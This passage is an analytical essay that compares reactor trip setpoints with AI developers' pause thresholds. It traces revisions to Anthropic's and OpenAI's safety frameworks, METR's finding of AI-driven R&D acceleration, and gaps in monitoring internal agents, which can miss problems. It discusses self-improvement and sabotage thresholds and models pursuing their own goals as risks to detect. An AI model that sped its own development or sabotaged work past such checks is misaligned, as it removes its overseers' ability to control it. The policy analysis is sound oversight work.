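A reactor's setpoint protects a limit that engineers can calculate, such as the temperature at which fuel fails. AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent limit. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, who were divided on whether fixed "red lines" were a good idea. One objection was that the more exactly a threshold is defined, the less it tracks the danger people worry about.

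Other industries can set a limit on risk itself. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable. They consider AI risk estimates too unreliable for such a limit, and recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

Even people who follow the same evidence disagree about where the limit is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. Amodei would continue, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Better detectors could narrow this disagreement, but voting among them cannot settle it, because the two sides would choose different setpoints.

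AI measurements are also slow. A pressure sensor reports continuously, but OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level. Slow checking makes false votes more likely to overlap. If each of four evaluations gives a false vote once every two and a half years and each vote stands for three months, the earlier formula, 12*L*²*T*, gives a false pause about every two years. Clearing false votes within a week would reduce that to about one every 27 years.

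A fixed waiting period would give slow tests time to finish. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical article reposted by Freedom Bunker, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. According to the article, he compares the waiting period to a control rod. Because the wait would apply whether or not any detector had found a problem, it is more like the rods' everyday job of regulating a running reactor than like a trip.

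There is also little experience from which to estimate error rates. Eide and colleagues had thousands of plant records and still had to infer some of the shared faults. Gomez and colleagues consider the number of recorded AI incidents too small for reliable baselines. OpenAI warns in its documentation on misalignment monitoring that its monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but gives no rates. According to IT Brief UK, the company cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring of internal agents misses in real use. The 10 and 20 per cent in the worked example are therefore only illustrations.

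Supporters of voting can reply that reactor designers also began with expert judgement. Combustion Engineering was modelling a 2oo4 system in 1971, and the plant records that Eide and colleagues analysed start only in 1984. The designers probably chose the vote before they had much operating experience to check it against. The American single-failure requirement doesn't depend on error rates either, because the system only has to keep working after any one failure. An AI developer could apply the same rule now, by checking that no single contaminated test, late report or broken monitor could prevent a needed pause.

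Expert judgement is a good substitute for missing error rates, but a weaker one for a missing limit. Early reactor designers could heat fuel and strain metal in a laboratory to find out when they failed. AI experts would have to use judgement to set the limit as well as to assess the detectors, and the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed did not agree on whether to set one.

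## Pressure to raise the thresholds for an AI pause

A developer that sets its own pause trigger can also change it, and any change that makes a pause less likely saves the developer money. The developer can raise the threshold, redefine the measure, require more confirmation before acting, add an exception for competition, or drop the duty to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have between them done all of these since 2023, partly for good reasons.

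### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

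The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the later revisions. The table's last column gives an estimate of how each revision affected the chance that the policy would force a pause.

| Version | Main changes | Forced pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety buffer; new threshold for AI research ability | Unclear |
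| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split into two levels | Slightly more likely |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Less likely |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Duty to pause depends on competitors; only the higher AI research level remains | Much less likely |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Less likely |
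| 3.2, April 2026 | An outside trust can order reviews of risk reports | No direct effect |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Unclear |

Anthropic's reasons for the 2024 changes were mostly practical. According to its policy page (2026), it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it doubled the interval between tests to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The old policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates.

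Reactor designers respond to uncertainty in the opposite way, by leaving a larger allowance between the setpoint and the limit when a sensor is less accurate. Anthropic's position is still understandable, since a sixfold buffer that nobody can measure gives little protection. But the company could have kept a larger, cruder margin until its measurements improved.

The February 2026 revision removed the lower of the two AI research thresholds, which concerned models able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that its models were not pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic added a threshold for models with opportunities for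 sabotage, which covers much of the same danger.

The May revision raised a weapons threshold in one respect and lowered it in another. In version 3.0 of the policy (2026), a model crossed the threshold by significantly helping a team, for example one with moderate resources and expert support, to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now a model has to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapons need only be as destructive as COVID-19.

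### How fast is too fast

The July revision concerns the threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic sees AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, or expects them to, and automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if normal progress multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9 each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81.

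The normal rate is now the faster of two figures: the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. Taking the faster one makes the threshold harder to reach.

The company also decided that a large contribution from AI does not count if overall progress is constant or slowing. Suppose that progress without AI fell to half its normal rate, and AI tools then tripled it. Overall progress would be 1.5 times normal, so this part of the threshold would not be met, even though AI accounted for most of the progress. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that a steady pace is not evidence of one. This is a fair way to define that danger, but developers could still lose track of research that AI mostly carries out, even at a steady pace.

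Part of the revision makes the trigger more sensitive, because Anthropic can act on an expected doubling without waiting to measure one.

### When Anthropic still has to pause

Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay development or release in only two situations. Both concern models that cross the AI research threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
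|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong safety case or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or close to them, have strong safety cases | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| Anything else | No duty to delay |

The last row follows from the other two. A single careless competitor can remove the duty to pause, and so can a lack of evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Missing evidence lets the work continue, whereas a missing signal in a de-energise-to-trip system counts towards a shutdown.

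The first promise also limits how long a pause can last. Anthropic would probably lose its lead within a few months, going by Amodei's estimate of how close American AI companies are to each other.

Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations. In version 3.1 it added that nothing in the policy prevents it from pausing.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

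The earlier rule for when a trip is worth it can include this argument. Let *r* be the chance that a competitor would cause the same disaster even if this developer paused. The pause then prevents only a fraction (1 − *r*) of the expected harm, so it is worthwhile when:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + (1 − *r*) × C_miss)

Suppose a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause. With no competitors, *r* is 0 and a developer should pause when the chance of danger is above about 1 in 1,000. If *r* is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. If the chance of danger is 1 in 200, every developer would rightly refuse to pause alone, although all of them would want to pause together.

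A reactor owner doesn't have this problem, because when one plant trips, other power stations supply the electricity without creating the danger that the trip avoided.

The argument depends on *r*, which the developer itself estimates. A developer that wants to continue has a reason to assume that its competitors are reckless. *r* can also fall if other developers join the pause. Amodei's own "Race to the Top" strategy relies on competitors copying responsible practices, partly because job candidates consider those practices when choosing an employer. If he is right about how strongly companies copy one another, a lone pause would achieve more than the policy assumes.

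Anthropic also wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It was therefore giving up the duty before a pause had caused it to lose its position.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. Version 2.2 of the policy (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that promise did not mention competitors. If Anthropic had meant it to depend on others, it could have written that. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. The formula omits this loss of trust, but a promise to pause can encourage competitors to make the same promise only if they expect the company to keep it.

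The damage could also affect AI regulation. According to GovAI, company frameworks like this one became a foundation for it in California, New York and the European Union.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In August 2026, the company pointed out that this was well before its models approached the capabilities the framework covers. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the changes as a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

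The revision also added an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but might now release one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's because they require OpenAI to act openly and remain more careful than its rival. Safeguards can still slowly weaken if each company adjusts its rules to be only slightly better than those of the least careful one.

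OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version had a Critical threshold for models persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The company now argues that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, which Mowshowitz finds unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The designers of the South Texas reactors also dropped a trip, but the NRC reviewed their safety report.

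The framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement has drawn the most detailed criticism. One sign that a model has reached it is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time to develop, and that this pace lasts for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before this condition was met.

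The trigger works like a setpoint with a time delay, so the figure is easy to check. At five times the normal pace, waiting seven months allows 35 months of progress, or nearly three years. If "several months" meant three, the wait would allow 15 months of progress. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling would allow far less, and none if the company acted on its expectations.

According to the same critique, OpenAI does not define a generation of models or say how to compare one with the next, and self-improvement was the only category in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested. The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be clearer, but tasks that long are slow and expensive to build and grade, so the evidence might also arrive late.

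In 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Its interim rule was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the company itself would decide when a halt ended.

The question became practical when Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

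Reaching Critical therefore restricted who could use the model but did not keep it off the market. This may be consistent with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which rules out deployment only until safeguards are sufficient. Withholding the model would also have had a drawback, because OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux operating system. The company has begun reporting its findings to the people who can fix the flaws.

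### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

On 2 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, its prospectus warned that it might soon meet its AI research threshold. Three days later METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the acceleration came from AI.

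The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold of 2, and the range extends well above and below it, so the data alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration".

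Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new text, in which the company has determined that it has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

If METR's suspicion about the July models was right, the trigger fired nearly four months late, which at twice the normal pace equals nearly eight months of ordinary progress. The declaration came five days after METR's report, which suggests that outside scrutiny helped, although Anthropic had already signalled the change. Anthropic also made the declaration in a document for investors, and a company can be sued for misleading statements in such documents. According to Playtech's *Anthropic Has Sounded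 the Alarm on AI Able to Improve Itself*, the founders acknowledged in a letter to investors that safe development might require a slower pace.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It now needs an outside review whenever its risk report covers a model that meets the threshold but omits important information. It has also promised to work on security, on testing its models' behaviour and on logging all its critical development activity. It would have to delay only in one of the two situations involving competitors.

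### Who controls the threshold

| | American reactor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the threshold | The NRC, at the owner's request | The board, at the request of the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| Who sees the full justification | NRC staff | The board, its advisory trust, at least 200 employees, and outside reviewers in some cases |
| Who learns of an event, and when | The NRC, within four hours of an unplanned scram | The public, within 30 days of a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk |
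| Whether rivals have the same rule | All American plants answer to the NRC | Each developer writes its own |

In the United States, the limits on trip setpoints are normally part of a plant's licence conditions, so an owner must ask the NRC before loosening them. Owners usually ask for changes that save them money, which is acceptable as long as someone with no stake in the savings checks the calculation. The direction of Anthropic's revisions is therefore weaker evidence against the company than the lack of an equivalent check.

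The NRC's method is slow. The Westinghouse owners waited two years for a decision on test intervals, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. If AI progress ran at double speed, a two-year review would cover four years of ordinary progress, and a badly written threshold would stay in force throughout. A regulator for AI would have to decide much faster, or let developers tighten thresholds immediately and require approval only for loosening them.

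Anthropic's outside reviewers see much more than the public does. The company had the right to redact METR's findings before publication and used it heavily. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Reactor makers also keep designs confidential from the public, but the NRC sees them and can refuse a request, whereas METR could only publish its disagreement.

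Rules also differ between reactors. Babcock & Wilcox plants can leave a failed channel in bypass indefinitely and many boiling-water reactors cannot, but the NRC set both rules to suit the equipment. An owner cannot loosen its own rule just because a competitor has a looser one.

### Outside judges and shared rules

Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate, ideally under national regulation that countries harmonise.

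Critics doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches the recommendation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's complaints about a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin said the bill would override significant parts of state law and set a very high threshold for the federal government to block a model. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

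Embedded evaluators are further along, since Anthropic already works with some. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Evaluators and auditors can reveal that a threshold has been weakened, but they cannot restore it.

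Coordinated pausing would address the competition argument even if some developers did not join. In the example above, with a 1 in 200 chance of danger, each developer refuses to pause alone because *r* is 0.9. If enough rivals joined to reduce *r* to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 500 and a pause would be worthwhile. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. General support is much less than an agreement on dates and thresholds, and competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back products unless a government allows it.

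OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, partly so that careful companies do not suffer commercially. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence if Humanity Cannot Control It*, developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. At the first, they would have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough.

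OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure and leaves less room for argument than a judgement about dangerous skills. But all developers would need to test on the same unpublished text, and the score would not capture skills gained in later training. OpenAI also wants the limits to move as safety improves, so somebody would still have to decide when to raise them.

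### Pauses that no rule required

Commercial pressure is not the whole explanation, because companies still paused after they had removed the duty to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after Anthropic's February revision. Anthropic's November delay to pretraining did not follow an incident.

OpenAI has also added requirements, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model can move from research to internal use and then to customers. The company says these requirements slow its releases. Its internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

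Amodei answered Calvin by listing choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the choices.

Outsiders cannot tell from the pauses or the revisions how much influence money had, because they cannot see the pauses that companies considered and rejected. Anthropic changed its AI research threshold in February and July 2026, as its models were getting close to it. That timing is consistent with a company trying to avoid a pause, but also with one that found the flaws in its definition only when it had to apply it.

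Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one is about a fifth of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The gap gives a rough idea of how far competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.
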